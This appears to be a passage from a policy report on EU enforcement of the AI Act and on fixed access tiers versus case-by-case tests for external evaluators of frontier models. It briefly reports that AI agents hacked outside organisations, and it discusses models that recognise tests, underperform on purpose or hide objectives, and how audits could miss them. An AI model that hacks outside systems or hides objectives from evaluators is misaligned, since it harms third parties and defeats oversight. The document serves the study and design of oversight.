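The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most seem to have concerned copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models were also asked about security.

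Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that in some of those questions the Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The answers could help the Commission at the necessity step, because a developer that already lets a private evaluator read activations through an interface can't easily claim that no safe interface exists.

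In September a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). When assessing compliance, the Commission can demand access to a model only if information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so gaps in voluntary documents might not be enough to justify a demand.

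The investigation has also raised a question about legitimate aim. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this means the Commission has no power over such tests. If they are right, a developer could defeat a demand about an unreleased model before anyone discussed what kind of access to give, such as weights or an interface. The Commission could still evaluate a released model for the same tendencies, but possibly months after the incident.

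A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a fine of up to €600 million. Such a company is unlikely to choose paying the fine over granting access, especially as the Commission can also restrict its model.

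The AI Office has said little publicly about how many people could carry out an evaluation. The Commission says it has built up the structures and skills it needs, and Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Staffing matters to proportionality because demanding access achieves nothing if nobody has time to use it.

All the formal steps reported by early December were requests for information. No decision demanding access to a model, or court challenge to one, seems to have become public, though the Commission could have demanded access without announcing it. It also has less need to demand access while developers cooperate, as Anthropic did over Mythos.

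The new rules give developers no way to contest the terms of access before complying, although AI & Partners complained about this when the rules were in draft. A developer could still ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision and to suspend it in the meantime, as Meta did over a demand for its employees' documents. It would have to act quickly if the demand covered a copy of the model's weights.

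## Fixed access tiers compared with case-by-case tests

A four-step proportionality test takes time that evaluators rarely have. Meta and the Commission spent months negotiating over which search terms and employees to include, while some evaluators have had less than a week with a new model. An alternative is to define a few levels of access in advance and assign each model to one.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

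Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels in January 2026. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how much time they get. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chain of thought, a helpful-only version, the option to switch off safety filters | Dangerous topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and models that pose low systemic risk |
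| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Adds a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the evaluation, or models that secure tools can protect |

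Evaluators get at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. The 20-day minimum comes from the EU's Code of Practice. Even AL1 would be a large improvement for an evaluator used to getting a week.

The Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards mentioned in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This ties the levels to developers' current practice, which changes quickly, as OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire showed.

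The triggers also overlap. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for a significant jump in capability, but also AL3 for such a jump if the release decision depends on the evaluation. Testing before release is often done only to inform that decision, so a developer and an evaluator could assign the same model to different levels. Charnock and colleagues present the triggers as suggestions and leave the exact conditions for deeper access to future research.

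Brundage and colleagues base access on the conclusion an auditor wants to reach. Their four assurance levels describe how confident the auditor can be about a whole company, and that determines how much access the auditor needs. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, chains of thought, logits | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate deception, problems outside the audited system |
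| AAL-2 | Months | Partial view of internals, internal documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, problems in areas they didn't sample |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough to verify systems, hardware and governance against active deception | Several million dollars a year | Unknown evasion techniques, compromised hardware |

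Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Beyond these recommendations, they decline to say when each level should apply.

The levels focus on companies because an auditor who examines only a well-behaved flagship model may miss a riskier one that the company uses internally. That is a good reason to audit companies, but this focus makes the levels less useful for deciding a particular access request. A company's trivial update and its riskiest release could both fall under AAL-2.

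The two schemes also differ in their details. AAL-1 includes logits, but Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box access, which starts at AL2. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt shared access tiers, which would at least prevent such confusion.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, ties access to the outside assessor's task. It distinguishes between confirming the developer's own tests, checking its safety claims with independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Independent testing usually needs more hands-on access than confirmation. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous capability threshold, but a model near one may also need independent tests.

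The Forum says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary", and that developers should protect training data and weights. The first rule resembles the necessity step, except that the developer decides what is necessary. The developer's own tests also help determine how close a model is to a threshold. If those tests underestimate how close the model is, it will get less of the outside scrutiny that might have exposed the mistake.

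### Parity with the developer's staff

Another proposal bases external access on how many people can use the model, regardless of its capabilities. Once at least ten people at a developer have access, at least one person at METR must have it too. The rule began as an informal suggestion for developers to adopt through public agreements, and a law could replace METR with any government-approved auditor.

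The parity rule is easy to apply, and it covers models that the developer never releases. It also keeps the added burden small. If everyone with access adds the same risk of a leak, one outsider raises the risk by 10 per cent when ten employees have access and by 0.1 per cent when a thousand do.

*Model access for third parties* argues for a broader parity rule that would cover safety researchers and auditors in general. It lists several ways outsiders can get worse access than a developer's staff: the developer may not release its best model, may release it months late, or may add safeguards that its own staff don't face. According to one comment on the post, Apollo could use Anthropic's Claude Fable only with strict filters on AI research. If ten Anthropic employees could use Fable without those filters, a parity rule that covered Apollo would let it do the same.

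But the post is mainly about outsiders using models to speed up their own work. Another commenter pointed out that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as fine-tuning and reading internals. If ten employees can chat with a model, the rule entitles METR to chat with it too. The rule would cover activations only if the employee threshold applied separately to each kind of access, and even then a developer with only six people reading activations would not have to share them with METR. The EU's rules avoid this problem by letting the Commission demand any access that employees have, however few have it.

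### What rules and standards cost

Access tiers are what lawyers call rules, like a speed limit, and the proportionality test is a standard, like a ban on driving unreasonably fast. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to apply, because the people involved have to work out the answer in each case. Rules can also cover cases they shouldn't and miss cases they should.

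Let *W* be the extra cost of writing tiers and *n* the number of requests they handle before they go out of date. Handling a request costs *a* under the tiers and *b* under the four-step test, and *e* is the average cost per request of assigning the wrong tier. If the four-step test makes no mistakes, tiers are cheaper when

*n*(*b* − *a* − *e*) > *W*

Suppose that writing the tiers takes 600 person-days, that a request takes 1 person-day under the tiers and 15 under the test, and that mistakes made under the tiers add the equivalent of 5 person-days per request. The tiers then save 9 person-days per request and make up for the time spent writing them after 67 requests. If five developers each release four models a year and four evaluators ask for access to each model, there are 80 requests a year. The tiers are therefore worth writing if they last a year, but not if they last only six months,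 because they would handle just 40 requests.

Fast progress favours tiers because frequent releases produce more requests, but it also makes the tiers obsolete sooner. A trigger based on improvement over the previous model should last longer than one based on a particular test score, which becomes useless once every new model exceeds it.

Tiers have a clearer advantage when evaluations are short. Three days of argument before testing starts would use up 60 per cent of a five-day evaluation, but only 15 per cent of a 20-day one. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. For example, a developer that knows a capability jump will entitle evaluators to fine-tuning can build the interface for it before the model is ready.

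Fixed access tiers can make fine distinctions. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A rule can contain dozens of exceptions, provided its drafters thought of them beforehand.

### Three requests for access

The first of three imaginary requests concerns a minor update, which Charnock and colleagues would assign to AL1. Under the four-step test, the aim is to find out whether the update changed the risks that evaluators found earlier. They can mostly do this by running their old tests on both versions, with the chain of thought visible and the safeguards off, and AL1 provides this access. The four-step test might allow less time than AL1's 20 business days, since rerunning existing tests probably doesn't take that long.

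The two methods give different results if the update is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge. Che and colleagues recovered such knowledge by fine-tuning when prompts had failed, so the proportionality test would probably allow fine-tuning. AL1 doesn't include fine-tuning, and a developer could honestly call the update minor.

When a release brings a large capability jump, AL2 and the four-step test both let evaluators fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Their view is more optimistic than Hurel and colleagues' ratings, but it is reasonable if evaluators fine-tune a separate instance on the developer's servers.

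However, if the release depends on the evaluation, the same model could qualify for AL3, which would also give the evaluator activations, gradients and a breakdown of the training data. The experiments gave only weak evidence that activations help to measure dangerous abilities, so access to all three would probably fail the proportionality test.

The third request concerns a model barely more capable than its predecessor, but whose chains of thought suggest that it recognises tests and may be hiding an objective. Since the triggers depend mostly on capability, the evaluator would probably get AL1 access, which excludes activations. The four-step test would allow the evaluator to read activations through a hosted interface, as in the earlier calculation. AL3 access would include the activations, but it would also reveal filter thresholds and other secrets that have little to do with the suspicion.

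An auditor working at AAL-2 would do better, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to use model internals to investigate sandbagging. But such an audit takes months, and a developer may want to release the model next week.

| Request | Access levels | Four-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Minor update | AL1 for at least 20 business days | Similar access, perhaps for less time, with fine-tuning if the update removes a dangerous ability |
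| Large capability jump | AL2, or AL3 if the release depends on the result | Fine-tuning on the developer's servers, probably without activations |
| Suspected hidden objective | Probably AL1 | Activations through a hosted interface |

Fixed tiers and case-by-case tests agree fairly well when capability is the main concern. They disagree when the reason for deeper access is something else, because capability is then a poor guide to what the evaluator needs.

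### Tiers with written departures

The following design is original to this report, and nobody has tried it. It uses the four steps of the proportionality test to set the access tiers in advance, and only someone who wants to depart from the tiers has to write a four-step justification.

- The *base tier* covers every new version and provides queries, chains of thought and a version without safeguards.
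- The *fine-tuning tier* applies after a large capability jump, or when a developer says it has removed a dangerous ability. It adds fine-tuning of a separate instance on the developer's servers.
- The *activations tier* applies when there is a documented sign that the model recognises tests, underperforms on purpose or hides an objective. It adds activations through a hosted interface.

A model can qualify for evaluator access to fine-tuning, activations or both. Evaluators get 20 business days in every tier, and no tier includes a copy of the weights.

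A committee of developers, evaluators and independent researchers writes the tiers and publishes its reasons at each of the four steps. Developers must not have a majority. Developers and evaluators then adopt the tiers in their contracts and name an adjudicator, with a technical adviser, before any dispute arises. This follows Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that independent mediators resolve access disputes quickly. In the EU, the Commission would still decide on its own demands, but it could publish the tiers as guidance and explain any departure from them.

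An evaluator that wants more access than its tier provides, or a developer that wants to offer less, bears the burden of proof. Either must show that its case is more likely right than wrong, but an evaluator that wants a copy of the weights must meet a higher standard because nobody can undo a theft of the weights. In every dispute, the developer must document the costs and risks, and the adjudicator holds any missing evidence against the developer. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

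Evaluators must show that they can keep secrets before they get any access. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes some suitable precautions. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it or see its outputs, and METR staff refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

A request for a departure may be no longer than two pages. The other party has two business days to reply, and the adjudicator decides within five business days of the request. The evaluator keeps working with the access its tier provides, and gets extra time at the end for any tests that the dispute delayed.

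If the adjudicator misses the deadline, the evaluator keeps the access its tier provides. If a developer fails to reply to a request for more access, the evaluator gets what it asked for, as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers. A developer might still defy the adjudicator, and a private evaluator could do little to stop it quickly. The evaluator could publish the request and the decision, and state which conclusions it can't support without the access.

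Each decision expires when the developer replaces the model. The committee reviews the tiers every six months, or sooner if someone steals a model, if a new experiment changes the evidence, or if adjudicators grant departures from them in more than a fifth of cases. If adjudicators keep granting the same departure, the committee should add it to the tiers. In Kaplow's terms, this turns a standard into a rule once enough cases have shown what the answer should be.

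Suppose an evaluator in the activations tier also wants to search the training data. The aim is legitimate, and the 2025 game with a planted objective gives some evidence that the search is suitable. Searching in a secured room would reveal as much as having a copy of the files, so giving the evaluator a copy fails the necessity step. The adjudicator could reasonably allow a few days of searching in the room, which would burden the developer far less than handing over the files.

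The design saves effort only if disputes are rare. With the earlier figures of 1 person-day to apply a tier and 15 to apply the test, the average request takes 2.5 person-days if one in ten leads to a dispute. If every request does, the average is 16, compared with 15 if there were no tiers. Developers with large legal teams might dispute every request to wear evaluators down, so the contract should make a party that argues a hopeless case pay the costs.

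### Models that give no warning

The most serious objection to this design is that evaluators need a warning sign before they can read activations, and a model that hides its objective well may not produce one. An evaluator could ask for an exception, but it would bear the burden of proof without the access most likely to provide the evidence. Apollo's request has a similar gap because it also depends on suspicion.

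The gap matters less now because several recent models have shown signs of recognising tests, and their successors may well do so. But if a later model showed fewer signs, evaluators would lose access to its activations just when they needed them to find out why. The committee could prevent this by keeping successors in the activations tier until evaluators have examined at least one that shows no such signs.

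That wouldn't help with a new family of models that had never given a warning. The committee could open the activations of one such release in four, chosen at random. If the tools detect a hidden objective half the time, evaluators would have a 12.5 per cent chance of catching it in any one release. If the objective persisted through four releases and each check were independent, the chance would rise to

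1 − 0.875⁴ ≈ 41 per cent

With access to every release, the figure would be 94 per cent. Both figures are too high, because a tool that misses an objective once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

Random checks also fit poorly with a test that requires a reason for each intrusion, since nothing distinguishes the chosen model from the others. A court might accept the programme as a whole, as many countries accept random breath tests for drivers. The committee would then have to justify the burden on developers whose models have no hidden problems, and for that it would need detection rates that nobody has yet measured on a frontier model.
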